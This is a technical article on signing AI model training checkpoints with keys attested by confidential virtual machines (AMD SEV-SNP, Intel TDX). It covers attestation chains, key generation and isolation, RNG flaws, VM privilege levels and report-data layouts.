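# Signing model checkpoints with a key that a confidential VM has attested

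## What the construction does and the parts it relies on

Attested checkpoint signing ties a model's weights to the software that produced them and the hardware it ran on. The training job runs in a confidential virtual machine (confidential VM), whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host computer. Software inside the VM creates a signing key, and the processor then issues a signed report that identifies the code the VM started with and includes a hash of the key. For the rest of the run, the job uses that key to sign its checkpoints, the saved states from which training can resume. A recipient of the weights can follow the signatures from the file back to the chip maker.

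Signed checkpoints are needed because a weights file holds only numbers and a description of their layout. It doesn't identify the job that produced it, the code that updated the numbers or the data that the job read, so outsiders have to take the developer's word for all three. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, complain that scientific claims in machine learning therefore rest at first on trust in the trainer, and that the traditional check, repeating the training run, is too expensive to be practical. Governments have the same problem with more at stake. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that frontier developers may soon have to make credible guarantees about what they do and do not train, preferably without revealing how they train it.

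An ordinary signature on a checkpoint shows only that someone with the key signed it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype training platform that signs every model and its accompanying record with a single key pair, which the platform manages. This gives a sound integrity check to a verifier who trusts the operator, but very little to one who doesn't, because whoever controls the key can sign a record of a job that never ran. Signing more detail does not solve this problem. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about datasets, code commits, library versions, hyperparameters, accelerators and logs, all bound to the digest of the finished model. The binding prevents anyone from moving the claims to another model, but the signer can still make false claims. With a confidential VM, a known piece of code holds the key instead of a person or a company.

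### Hashes, signatures and checkpoints

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest. SHA-256, a very common hash function, produces a 32-byte digest. The same input always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different inputs that share one, so a digest can stand in for a whole file. If a developer publishes a file's digest and a user computes the same digest from a download, the download is identical to the developer's file.

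A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The private key signs data, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. Forging a signature without the private key is infeasible. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain party or device. Certificates can form a chain in which each key certifies the next. A verifier (whoever checks the evidence and decides whether to accept it) can then start from one trusted public key, the root, and follow the chain to a newly created key.

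The construction signs the checkpoint. Besides the weights, a checkpoint usually contains the optimiser state, which is the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight and needs to resume after a crash. In a large job the software splits each checkpoint across many files, but the signature covers one digest that represents all of them.

### What the processor measures and signs

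On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, the host software that runs the virtual machines, can read and change everything inside them. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the two main technologies for confidential VMs on servers, remove that access. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes AMD's threat model, in which the cloud provider may run a malicious hypervisor, attach malicious devices, misconfigure the platform or start the VM from an altered image. The customer relies on the provider only for availability (actually running the VM).

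An altered image would defeat everything else, so the processor's firmware measures the VM as it starts. The hypervisor loads the VM's initial memory page by page, and for each page the firmware updates a running digest LD. Powell gives the rule, slightly simplified, as

LD := Hash(LD || page || metadata)

where || joins pieces of data end to end and the metadata describes the type of page. The final value is the launch measurement. It depends on every page and on their order, so a hypervisor that swaps a single page ends up with a different measurement.

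*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) describes how Intel's TDX splits the record between two kinds of register. A 48-byte register called MRTD holds a hash of the VM's virtual firmware and cannot change while the VM exists. Four more registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, accumulate data from later stages. Each addition replaces the old value with SHA-384(old value || new data). Software can add to these registers but cannot erase anything from them.

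A hash of the firmware contains no information about the training script, so each stage, from firmware to kernel to training program, has to check or record the next one before handing over control. If one stage loads something without checking or recording it, the evidence does not cover that component or anything loaded after it.

Once the VM is running, software inside it can ask for an attestation report at any time. On SEV-SNP the request passes through the hypervisor in encrypted form, so the hypervisor relays it without being able to read or alter it. The report that comes back contains the launch measurement, the policy under which the VM runs (whether the host may debug it, for instance), an identifier of the chip and the TCB version, meaning the version numbers of the firmware and microcode on which the protection depends. A key specific to the chip signs all of this. Intel's signed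 form has the name "quote". Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, reduce the general idea to one line:

σ = Sign(sk, (Hash(code), nonce))

Here sk is a private key that the hardware protects. The nonce is a fresh random value that the verifier picks so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

Real reports replace the nonce in this formula with a general-purpose field called the report data, 64 bytes that software in the VM fills as it likes. The processor copies these bytes into the report and signs them along with the rest, and Powell notes that the firmware does not interpret them. Linux exposes the field on both AMD and Intel machines. The kernel places no restriction on the content, according to *configfs tsm report* (2023) in the Linux kernel documentation, though the developers advise including a nonce. A hash of a public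 key fits with room left over.

A verifier can trust the key that signs the report because its certificate leads back to the chip maker. This vendor attestation key is distinct from the checkpoint signing key. On AMD's processors, a root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) of the individual chip. The chip derives its VCEK from a secret unique to itself and the firmware version numbers given in the report, so a different reported version has a different key and certificate. Intel's chain has an extra step. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) traces it from Intel's certification service to a Provisioning Certification Key for the particular machine, which certifies the key that signs quotes. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs issue a separate signed report, which a verifier needs as well as the CPU's because the GPUs do most of the arithmetic in training.

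### The chain, link by link

Let K be the public half of the checkpoint signing key and H a hash function. The construction has four links.

1. The vendor certifies the chip. The chip maker's certificate authority signs the public half of the vendor attestation key.
2. The chip signs a report. The vendor attestation key signs the launch measurement M, the TCB version T and the report data D as one block.
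3. The report carries the key's hash. Before asking for the report, software in the VM generates the checkpoint signing key and puts H(K) in D.
4. The key signs the checkpoint's digest. For each checkpoint the signer, the software that holds the private half, computes the digest c and signs a statement that contains c, the training step and the job's configuration.

All of these links are signatures except the hash in the report data, which connects the chip maker's half of the chain to the developer's half through an equality between two values. The connection holds because, according to AMD's firmware specification for SEV-SNP, a valid signature on the report proves that the 512 bits of report data came from the VM that the report describes. AMD gives the example of using this to associate a public key with a particular VM.

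Suppose a dishonest developer wants to pass off other weights as the output of an approved job. Replacing the weights changes the digest, which then no longer matches c. Editing the statement breaks its signature. A new key can sign a new statement, but the key's hash will not match D. The developer's best option is to rent a confidential VM, create a key in it and request a report for that key. The report is then genuine, and every signature in the chain verifies. Only the launch measurement M reveals the substitution, because the rented VM did not start with the approved code. A verifier who checks all the signatures but has no expected value of M to compare therefore learns almost nothing, since anyone with a cloud account can get a genuine report.

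That comparison can still pass when the private key exists outside the VM. The report data shows that software in the VM submitted H(K), but not that the VM generated K or that the private half exists nowhere else. An approved training program that reads a public key from a settings file and puts its hash in the report would produce the same chain, even if the private half were on the developer's laptop. The cryptography cannot rule this out, so somebody must read the measured code and confirm that it generates the key itself and never releases it. A key that leaks later does the same damage. *ExclaveFL* (2024), a paper on federated learning (in which several data holders train one model together), notes that an adversary who extracts an attested key from protected memory could send any model updates and still appear correctly attested.

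### What a valid chain establishes

By itself, a valid chain supports only the claim that software that started as M, on a genuine chip with firmware at version T, put H(K) in a report, and that someone holding the private half of K signed a statement naming c. If we also assume that the code in M keeps the private half to itself and that the hardware isolation held, then only that code can have held the private key. A verifier may then conclude that M, while running, recorded c as the digest of a checkpoint with the given configuration.

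How much to trust this depends on things outside the chain. For attestation in general, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists the quality of the hardware's isolation, how current the verifier's list of approved measurements is, and how trustworthy the chip maker's attestation infrastructure is. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* page describes TDX as protection against the host and against physical attacks, but *PAL\*M* (2026), a system that uses TDX to attest properties of large models, puts physical attacks such as tapping the memory bus out of scope. Petrie and Aarne think such schemes are probably not secure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access. This is a problem for checkpoint signing because a large developer may own the machines, and the developer's claims are the ones the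 verifier wants to check.

Even with perfect hardware, a launch measurement identifies code but doesn't show that the code is correct or safe. A program with a deliberate back door, or a bug that skips half the dataset, has a measurement as stable as a flawless program's, and the statements it signs will be authentic but may be wrong.

The signed configuration can include a digest of the training set, which fixes which data the job was meant to read and lets an auditor inspect the same files later. The digest does not show that the files are clean, because poisoned data also has a valid digest. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (2022), a survey, points out that an attacker can produce adversarial training data without breaching any protected hardware, for example by altering the physical surroundings that a sensor records.

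The chain also doesn't show whether the model is any good. It contains no test results unless the measured code ran tests and signed the outcome, and it doesn't explain why a model behaves as it does. It also doesn't cover what happened elsewhere, so a developer can run one attested job and an unattested one on other machines. Petrie and Aarne state that this kind of attestation makes workload records harder to falsify but doesn't prevent anyone from using other software.

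Some of these limits come from vouching for code instead of checking the computation. Liu and Sharma's system does check the computation. The trainer records a compact fingerprint of the model at every update, and the system replays a random sample of the updates to see whether they follow the declared procedure. For a model of about two billion parameters, they report that training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times the memory. A replay can catch an update that the declared procedure would not have produced, which no launch measurement can do. But the practical version depends on an obfuscated program on the trainer's own machine that the trainer must not be able to copy or modify. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. A confidential VM supplies a hardware basis for much the same assumption, so the two approaches look complementary.

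### Where the idea came from

The pieces are older than their combination. *GOAT* (2020) already has protected hardware signing a trained model. In that design an ordinary GPU does the training, while an Intel SGX enclave (a protected region inside a single program, smaller than a whole VM) checks the work on a random basis. If the enclave finds no violation, it signs

SHA256(SHA256(W) || version number || SHA256(dataset) || client's public key)

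where W stands for the weights. This is close to the signed statement in the fourth link, though it covers only the final model. Powell's slides of 2022 contain the third link in general form: the guest generates a key pair, puts the digest of the public key in the report data, and sends both to whoever needs to rely on them. He had secure channels and virtual security chips in mind, with no mention of model weights. *Fortify Your Foundations* (2024) suggested combining a dataset's hash and a model's hash with the hardware's certificate to prove which data had trained the model, but did not build it.

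The best-known commercial version is Verifiable Compute, from the start-up EQTY Lab. EQTY Lab (2024) announced it that December as a "notary" that records every data object and piece of code in training and inference, using Intel TDX and NVIDIA's H100 and H200 GPUs. According to Petrie and Aarne's April 2025 summary, which is more useful than the announcement, security keys in the CPU and GPU hardware sign a record of the software initially loaded, and a session key signs any data or code that the job loads afterwards. An auditor who receives detailed logs of the software and data can then use the signatures as evidence that the job ran as claimed. They add that the session key could also sign a certificate that a workload had passed some automated check, so that the auditor need not see the details.

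The session key plays almost the same role as the checkpoint signing key. Both are short-lived and carry trust from the hardware to things that did not exist when the VM started. In Petrie and Aarne's account, the session key signs what goes into training and the checkpoint signing key signs what comes out, along with the configuration, so a complete record needs both.

There is little independent evidence about the product. EQTY Lab (2025) reported a deployment on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs and advertised a speed-up of more than 400,000 times over "conventional methods". That claim is hard to assess because the company did not name the methods. By March 2026 EQTY Lab was promoting a follow-on product, Verifiable Runtime, for controlling AI agents.

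### An example job

As a hypothetical example, a training job runs on 16 machines with 8 GPUs each, 128 GPUs in total, and each machine hosts one confidential VM. The model has 70 billion parameters. Its weights take up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, and the optimiser state takes up 560 GB because it stores two four-byte running averages per parameter. One checkpoint is therefore 700 GB. If the job spreads it evenly, each machine holds 43.75 GB and each GPU about 5.5 GB.

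The job saves a checkpoint every hour for 30 days. If the developer keeps all 720 checkpoints, they take up 504 TB. Someone who downloads only the finished weights has 140 GB to hash and doesn't have the optimiser state saved with them. The checkpoint signing key has to stay usable for the whole month, even though machines will sometimes fail, and it has to stay secret for as long as anyone relies on its signatures.

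## Creating the key and keeping it away from the training code

The private half of the checkpoint signing key has to come into being after the confidential VM has started. It can't travel in the VM's image, because the image starts out unencrypted, and AMD (2020) warns in its white paper on SEV-SNP that it should therefore contain no secrets. Every VM that booted from the image would also have the same key. So the measured code has to create the key itself, in roughly this order:

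1. The hypervisor loads the initial image, normally the virtual firmware, the Linux kernel, the kernel's command line and the initial ramdisk (a small file system that Linux unpacks into memory as it boots). AMD's Secure Processor, a separate security processor on the CPU chip, measures all of it.
2. The kernel starts and seeds its random number generator from the CPU's hardware generator.
3. The signer, one of the programs in the initial ramdisk, generates a key pair. The VM has not yet mounted a disk, connected to a network or started Python.
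4. The signer puts the hash of the public key in the report data and requests a report. On an AMD machine it uses a kernel call named SNP_GET_REPORT, which the Linux kernel documentation's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation* describes.
5. The signer publishes the public key and the report, and the VM cuts off other programs' access to the interface that issues reports.
6. Training begins.

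According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer from the company Confidential.ai (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a typical launch does not measure file systems on disk or code that the VM downloads later. The signer therefore belongs in the initial ramdisk.

To confirm that the signer generates its own key, a reviewer should check that the source code has no branch that loads an existing one. Such a branch is easy to overlook because server software commonly generates a key only if it finds no key file, and whoever controls the disk could supply that file. The code should also have no function that returns the private key or logs it, and the kernel must not copy the signer's memory to swap space or a crash dump. The launch policy has to forbid debugging, since a host with debugging rights can read the VM's memory. The reviewer then has to connect the source to the measurement, which requires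 a build that produces identical bytes every time. Asad and colleagues note that a timestamp inside a binary is enough to change the result.

### Randomness

Anyone who can guess the key generator's seed can compute the private key without access to the VM. A good seed is hard to get in a confidential VM because Linux normally gathers unpredictability from events such as the timing of interrupts, which the host controls. Narayanan, Almási and colleagues (2023), in *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs*, consider this a significant problem that gets too little discussion. They rely on RDRAND and RDSEED, two processor instructions that return numbers from an on-chip random generator. In a confidential VM these numbers come straight from the hardware, whereas in an ordinary VM the instructions hand control to the hypervisor, which could tamper with the result.

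The key is then only as secure as that generator, and AMD's has failed at least twice. Narayanan and colleagues mention an older bug in which RDRAND returned a constant. In October 2025 AMD reported that RDSEED on its Zen 5 processors, which include the EPYC 9005 server line, could return zero more often than expected by chance while signalling success. The flaw affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form.

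Suppose a signer assembles a 256-bit seed from eight 32-bit results. Each false zero removes 32 bits of uncertainty. Two leave 192 bits, which nobody can search, but six leave only 64, which a well-funded attacker could search. If all eight were false zeros, every affected machine would have the same key. The bulletin gives no rate for the zeros, so it's hard to judge how likely several in one seed were.

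AMD advised software to use the 64-bit form, to treat a zero as a failure and try again, or to hide the instruction from programs altogether. It dated the microcode fix for the EPYC 9005 to 28 October 2025, five days after it first published the bulletin. A verifier can check for the fix because the TCB version includes the microcode version. The report lists several TCB versions, and the verifier needs to check the one at launch, because a machine that received the fix after the VM created its key would show newer microcode even though the key came from the faulty generator.

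As a precaution, Narayanan and colleagues suggest mixing the RDSEED output with the hash of a key that the Secure Processor derives for the VM. The host can't learn that key, but the key isn't fresh, because the Secure Processor derives the same one whenever the inputs are the same. The VM chooses some of those inputs, so the signer should request a key that depends on the launch measurement. Otherwise a different VM on the same chip might be able to obtain it.

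### The signature algorithm

Ed25519 is a sensible default. Its public keys are 32 bytes, its signatures are 64 bytes, and signing needs no randomness. Speed hardly matters, since the signer in the example job signs one short statement an hour.

The main alternative, ECDSA, is less forgiving. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh secret number k. With private key d, message hash h, group order n and a value r that depends only on k, the signature contains r and

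s = (h + r·d) / k mod n

If a weak random number generator produces the same k for two different messages, both ECDSA signatures have the same r. Anyone who sees them can compute k = (h₁ − h₂)/(s₁ − s₂) and then the private key d = (s₁·k − h₁)/r. Ed25519 avoids this by computing its equivalent of k from the private key and the message. Deterministic ECDSA does the same. ECDSA may be the only practical choice when the signer is a TPM, because few TPMs offer Ed25519.

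People may rely on a checkpoint's signature for many years, which is a reason to use an algorithm that resists quantum computers. The American standards body NIST published one, ML-DSA, in 2024, and its signatures of a few kilobytes are negligible next to a 700 GB checkpoint. But AMD signs its attestation reports with ECDSA, so an attacker with a quantum computer could forge the report without breaking the checkpoint signature. ML-DSA on the checkpoint therefore adds little until chip makers switch to quantum-resistant keys too.

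### Copies of a running VM

Randomness at boot doesn't help if someone copies the VM after it has created the key. Cloud operators routinely snapshot ordinary VMs and start several copies from one snapshot. Each copy would have the same private key and random number generator state, so two copies using ordinary ECDSA could expose the key by the arithmetic above.

SEV-SNP makes copying much harder, because the host sees only encrypted memory and the encryption key stays in the Secure Processor. The host can save a VM to disk, but the Secure Processor records an authentication tag and an address for every page and checks them when the page returns. The supported way to move a VM to another machine is through a migration agent, a separate confidential VM that the host can associate with the first one at launch. AMD explains that the two machines need not be online at the same time, so the agent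 can hold a saved state for later, and it could presumably restore that state on two machines. The attestation report identifies any migration agent, so a checkpoint verifier can reject VMs that have one.

A key can also be copied inside a VM. When a Linux process forks, the child gets a copy of the parent's memory, including any keys in it. Python training jobs often start their data-loading workers by forking, so a key in the main training process can end up in dozens of workers.

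### Why the training process should not hold the key

Even without forking, a Python process is a poor place to keep a private key. All the packages a program imports share its memory, so even a package that only formats log messages can search that memory for the key or replace the signing function with its own. Training programs import many packages. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the Python Package Index, and for several days people who installed the nightly build of PyTorch got it in place of a genuine dependency. It collected SSH keys and other files.

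Attestation does not stop a malicious package from stealing the key if the package was already in the image that the verifier approved. A thief needs to read only 32 bytes once and can then use the key from anywhere. A dishonest developer can also hide a leak in a dependency that no reviewer will open. If a small, separate signer holds the key, the reviewer can read all of the signer's code and then check whether anything else in the VM can reach its memory.

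The simplest way to keep the key away from the training code is to hold it in a second process under its own user account. The training program sends requests to that process over a local socket, and Linux stops one ordinary user's programs from reading the memory of another's. But an administrator (root) account can get around this, and training containers often run as root. The kernel can also read everything, and it includes the GPU driver, a large body of code.

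Restricting access to the attestation interface matters as much as restricting access to the key. Without stealing the signer's key, a training program that can call SNP_GET_REPORT can create its own and get a genuine report for it. That report would have the same launch measurement and come from the same chip as the signer's, so a verifier couldn't tell the two apart. The fifth step of the boot sequence therefore cuts off access to the interface, but if the signer and the training program are two processes, only the kernel enforces this.

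### A more privileged level inside the VM

SEV-SNP can enforce the separation in hardware by dividing a VM into four privilege levels (VMPLs), of which VMPL0 is the most privileged. These levels are independent of the division between the kernel and user programs, so a kernel at VMPL2 can't access memory reserved for VMPL0. A secure VM service module (SVSM), such as the open-source COCONUT-SVSM, usually runs at VMPL0. It is a small program that provides services to the less privileged operating system. Existing systems use such modules for key management, according to *PS-UIE* (2026), a paper on checking the integrity of programs inside confidential VMs.

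The hardware keeps a table with an entry for every 4 KB page of memory. Each entry has separate read, write and execute permissions for each of the four levels. When the VM accepts a new page, VMPL0 gets full access and the other levels get none. VMPL0 can then grant access to lower levels. No level can raise its own permissions, grant any to a higher level or grant more than it has.

Asad and colleagues describe a VM with the service module at VMPL0 and the operating system at VMPL2. VMPL0 can read all of the VM's private memory. VMPL2 can read whatever VMPL0 has granted it, in practice nearly everything except the service module's own pages. VMPL1 and VMPL3 start with no access and can read only what a more privileged level grants them. If the signer is in the service module, an attacker with complete control of the Linux kernel gets a hardware fault when trying to read the key.

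The levels also show up in attestation reports:

1. At launch the Secure Processor creates four communication keys, one for each level, and writes them to a page of the VM's encrypted memory. The hypervisor never sees them.
2. The service module starts first and erases the VMPL0 key from that page, so the operating system finds only the keys for lower levels.
3. A program that wants a report writes a request containing the report data and a VMPL number, and encrypts it under the communication key for its own level.
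4. The Secure Processor decrypts the request, which also establishes which level's key the sender used. It accepts a VMPL number for that level or a less privileged one, and refuses a more privileged one.
5. The Secure Processor copies the VMPL number into the report next to the launch measurement and the report data, and signs all of them together.

A kernel at VMPL2 therefore can't get a report marked VMPL0. It lacks the key for step 3, and editing the VMPL number in a finished report would break the signature. It can create its own key and get a report for it, but that report will be marked VMPL2, so a verifier who requires VMPL0 will reject it.

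The verifier has to check the launch measurement as well as the VMPL number. Narayanan and colleagues consider a malicious cloud provider that starts the VM without a service module, so the operating system runs at VMPL0 and can get genuine VMPL0 reports for any key. A developer who wants to cheat could do the same. One comparison of the launch measurement covers both the service module and the operating system's initial image, because the firmware measures them into a single digest.

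A virtual CPU runs at one level at a time, and the VM has to ask the hypervisor to switch it, as *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes. A hostile hypervisor can therefore prevent the service module from running. The operating system can detect this because it sets a flag before each call that only the service module clears. The attacker can block a signature this way but can't forge one.

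*Cabin* (2024) takes the opposite approach, trusting the operating system and confining untrusted programs to a less privileged level. For checkpoint signing, this would confine the Python code and leave the signer with the kernel. This arrangement would contain a malicious package, but a flaw in the kernel or the GPU driver would still expose the key.

### A virtual TPM as the signer

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that creates keys and signs with them without releasing them. Narayanan and colleagues run a software version, a virtual TPM (vTPM), in a service module at VMPL0. At each boot, the vTPM uses RDRAND and RDSEED to create a new identity key, called the endorsement key. It puts the digest of the public half in the report data of an attestation report and stores the report in the slot where a physical TPM keeps its manufacturer's certificate. The vTPM has no state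 on disk for the host to steal or roll back, and its keys disappear when the VM shuts down.

An attacker who takes over the operating system could start a second vTPM there and redirect all requests to it. The attack fails because the false vTPM's public key doesn't match the digest in the attestation report, and the attacker can't get a new VMPL0 report containing the false key's digest.

A checkpoint-signing key held in a vTPM can come with evidence that a plain key lacks. Under the TPM standard, each key has attributes that record whether the TPM generated it and whether it may move to another TPM. The vTPM can sign a statement of those attributes, which mostly settles whether the key was imported or can be exported, if the vTPM's own code is sound.

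Narayanan and colleagues added 1,500 lines to AMD's service module. They also had to include the WolfSSL cryptography library, Microsoft's reference TPM and a small C library, and they assume that WolfSSL and the reference TPM have no bugs. A signer that only signs checkpoints would need much less code.

Their vTPM answered a request for a signed quote five times as fast as a vTPM running on the host, and was also faster on the three other commands they measured. They report that a physical TPM took 262 milliseconds per quote, 25,000 times as long as their vTPM. That implies their vTPM took about 10 microseconds, which looks too fast for a public-key signature that also passes through the hypervisor twice. But even if the true time were a thousand times longer, the delay would be negligible for a job that signs once an hour.

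Customers can't always choose this design. Suzaki tested SEV-SNP machines at four cloud providers and reported the results in *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample* (2026):

| Cloud | VMPL of the customer's operating system | Do TPM keys survive a reboot? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 0 | Yes |
| Azure | 0 in the report, but possibly 2 | Yes |
| Google Cloud | 0 | Yes |
| Sakura | 2 | No |

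Where the customer's operating system runs at VMPL0, there is no more privileged level for a signer. All four clouds offer a vTPM, but Suzaki suspects that the processor's attestation may not cover those of AWS, Azure and Google. He also leaves open whether the providers store the surviving keys safely. A developer who signs checkpoints with a provider's vTPM may therefore be trusting the provider again, which the confidential VM was supposed to avoid.

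### TDX partitioning and separate signing VMs

Intel's TDX has no VMPLs. Its nearest equivalent, TD partitioning, lets the first software in the VM act as a small hypervisor and run the operating system as a guest inside the VM. The small hypervisor decides which memory its guest can see, so it can keep a signer in memory the guest can't read. However, a TDX quote has no field for the level that requested it, so the small hypervisor has to control its guest's requests for reports, and a verifier has to confirm from the measured code that it does. Narayanan and colleagues think their vTPM design would carry over to other hardware that can isolate the vTPM from the guest in this way.

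Another option is a second, much smaller confidential VM that only signs. An earlier system, CoCoTPM, similarly uses one confidential VM to run vTPMs for all the others on the machine. Narayanan and colleagues criticise it because a malicious VM could attack or overload the shared one, and because the two VMs need an encrypted connection and a reliable way to identify each other. Giving each VM its own companion would avoid the sharing but use up more of the processor's limited number of identifiers for encrypted VMs.

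For checkpoint signing, the bigger drawback of a separate signing VM is that the key's attestation report no longer covers the training code. The signing VM therefore has to require an attestation report from the training VM, check it, and include the training VM's measurement in everything it signs. However, one signer could serve all 16 machines of the example job.

### A signer that signs whatever it receives

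All these designs keep the key from leaving, but they don't stop someone from using it where it is. In the example job, suppose an attacker, or the developer, controls the training process, and the signer accepts a digest and a step number and returns a signed statement. The attacker can train a different model on other machines and send its digest to the signer with a plausible step number. The signer signs, and every link of the chain verifies. The report correctly shows an approved signer at VMPL0, but the signed statement is false. Isolation still limits the damage, because the attacker can get false statements signed only while the VM runs, and the signer can number its statements so that extra ones stand out.

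A better signer reads the checkpoint and computes the digest itself. At VMPL0 it can also revoke the operating system's write access to the checkpoint's pages while it works, so that nobody can swap the data between hashing and signing. Hashing each machine's 43.75 GB share of a checkpoint at an assumed 2 GB per second takes about 22 seconds of one core's time per hour, or 0.6%. That core can't run the training code meanwhile, so the signer should work in short slices.

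This rules out signatures on weights that were never in the VM. The attacker must now bring 700 GB of false weights into the job and place them where the signer reads the checkpoint. That takes more work and leaves more traces, but the signer still can't distinguish a checkpoint that training produced from one that somebody copied in. During training, the live weights are in the GPUs' memory. A signer at VMPL0 can read all of the VM's private memory, but it has no GPU driver, so it depends on the untrusted software to fetch the weights.

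### A small trusted core with untrusted GPUs

One solution is to let the protected code hold the weights and apply every update. Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a system like this in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* for differentially private training, which limits the influence of each person's data by clipping the gradients (the computed directions of change) and adding random noise. The protected code runs on the CPU and keeps the model, the optimiser state and the random numbers. Unprotected GPUs compute the clipped gradients and send them back, and the protected code adds the noise and updates the weights. A signer inside the protected code would already have the weights it signs.

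The trainer can still cheat by sending false gradients. In plain gradient descent the new weights are θ − η·g, where θ is the old weights, η the learning rate and g the gradient. A trainer who wants some other model θ* can send g = (θ − θ*)/η and reach it in one step. If the core rejects any gradient longer than C, one false gradient can shift the weights by at most η·C, so reaching a distant θ* takes many steps. The trainer could still keep a second model outside the system and pull the official one towards it a little at a time.

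To catch cheating by the trainer, the core recomputes a random sample of the gradients, as GOAT's enclave and Liu and Sharma's replays check a sample of the work. If the core checks each step with probability p and the trainer cheats on M steps, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^M. For example, if p is 5% and the trainer cheats on 50 steps, the chance is about 92%.

Exact comparison doesn't work, because GPUs and CPUs round differently. Any tolerance for these differences would also let a dishonest trainer cheat by slightly less than the tolerance on every step. Ge and colleagues therefore add up the small discrepancies on checked steps and abort the run when the total passes a limit. When a discrepancy is unusually large, the core repeats the calculation at higher precision before deciding.

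They measured an overhead of 4.4% to 14.9% over ordinary private training on GPUs, whereas running everything in the protected CPU environment took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long for language models. They also tested how much a trainer gains from a few false steps. Taking 50 false steps, under 1% of the steps in the language-model runs, improved accuracy or text quality by less than one point on every task but one, where the gain was about 2.3 points. They don't claim that these tests cover every attack. They measured gains in performance and leaks of training data, so the results provide little evidence about a trainer who wants to plant a back door, which might take fewer steps.

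The overhead may not be the same for large training runs. Ge and colleagues' language models were far smaller than 70 billion parameters, and they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example job, the protected code would have to hold 700 GB of weights and optimiser state, update all of it at every step, and recompute some of the 70-billion-parameter model's gradients on CPUs.

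## Encoding the key and its context in 64 bytes of report data

The signer has to represent its public key in the 64 bytes of report data. On an AMD machine, these bytes come first in the request message, before the VMPL number. In the 1,184-byte report, they start at byte 80, within the 672 bytes that the Secure Processor signs. According to AMD, the host can also request a report about a VM, but the firmware then fills the report data with zeros and puts a special value in the VMPL field. The host therefore can't attach its own key to a VM it runs.

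TDX needs an extra step. Software in the VM passes the 64 bytes to the TDX module, the Intel software that manages confidential VMs on the machine (Intel, 2023). The module adds the VM's measurements and returns a local report, which only that machine can check. A separate protected program, the quoting enclave, checks the local report and signs it to produce a quote. The report data are the last 64 bytes of the signed part, starting at byte 568 of a version 4 quote.

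Like the hardware, Intel's verification library doesn't interpret the 64 bytes. It checks the signatures and the TCB version but leaves the verifier to check the quote's contents, so a quote with 64 zero bytes passes just as one with a key's hash does. The developer and the verifier therefore have to agree on a layout.

### Four layouts

In the table, K is the public key, n is a 32-byte nonce, and R is a record that describes the key.

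| Contents of the 64 bytes | What they bind | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| K itself, with zeros after it if it is short | The key | Its algorithm, purpose and run, and when the VM requested the report |
| SHA-256(K), then 32 zero bytes | A key of any length | The same |
| SHA-256(K), then n | The key and a nonce | The key's algorithm, purpose and run |
| SHA-512(R) | Everything in R | Whether the contents of R are true |

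A raw key is the easiest to use, because the verifier can read it straight from the report. An Ed25519 key takes up half the field, and the two coordinates of a key on the P-256 curve fill it exactly. Longer keys don't fit, and even the smallest ML-DSA public key is 1,312 bytes. A field that contains only a raw key also doesn't show what type of key it holds. For example, X25519 keys, which two parties use to agree on a shared secret, are 32 bytes long, just like Ed25519 keys.

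Hashing removes the limit on length. Intel uses the padded hash for its own attestation key. The quoting enclave's report data contain SHA-256(attestation key || authentication data), followed by 32 zero bytes. A verifier that uses this layout has to check the zeros too, because if it compares only the first 32 bytes, a report in the third layout will also pass, even if another program requested it for another reason.

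The nonce in the third layout shows that the report is fresh, but only to whoever chose the nonce. Contrast, a system from Edgeless Systems for running confidential containers, instead uses a single digest of the verifier's nonce and the VM's public TLS key as its report data, according to its documentation. The verifier has both values and can recompute the digest.

The fourth layout can bind as much context as the developer likes, but the verifier can't recover the record from its hash, so the developer has to publish the record with the report. If the record is lost, the report is useless. SHA-512 is convenient because its output fills the field, so the layout needs no padding rule. SHA-256 is also secure enough, since finding two records with the same digest would take about 2^128 attempts. A developer who wants the nonce to stay visible can use SHA-256(R) followed by n, and a 32-byte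 digest also fits the nonce field of a GPU's report.

### What the record should contain

The record needs a purpose label because a training VM may have more than one key. Suppose the image also runs a web server that lets engineers watch the training loss. At boot, the server creates a TLS key and requests a report for it, so that visitors can check that they have reached the confidential VM. If the server and the signer both use the padded hash, their reports have the same launch measurement, TCB version and layout.

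An attacker now steals the TLS key, which may be easier than stealing the checkpoint signing key because the web server accepts connections from the network. The attacker uses it to sign a statement about some other model, then sends the verifier the statement, the TLS public key and the report for that key. The verifier finds an approved measurement, a matching hash and a valid signature, so it accepts the TLS key as the checkpoint signing key. Requiring VMPL0 would stop this, but only if the signer runs at VMPL0 and the web server doesn't.

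A label fixes the problem at every level. The signer includes a fixed text such as "checkpoint-key" in the record, and the verifier includes the text it expects when it recomputes the hash. The TLS report fails because its report data are not the hash of any record with that text. The verifier must compare the label with a constant, since a verifier that accepts whatever label arrives could again accept a report made for another purpose. TLS 1.3 servers likewise sign a fixed phrase along with the connection data, so nobody can pass off the signature as something else.

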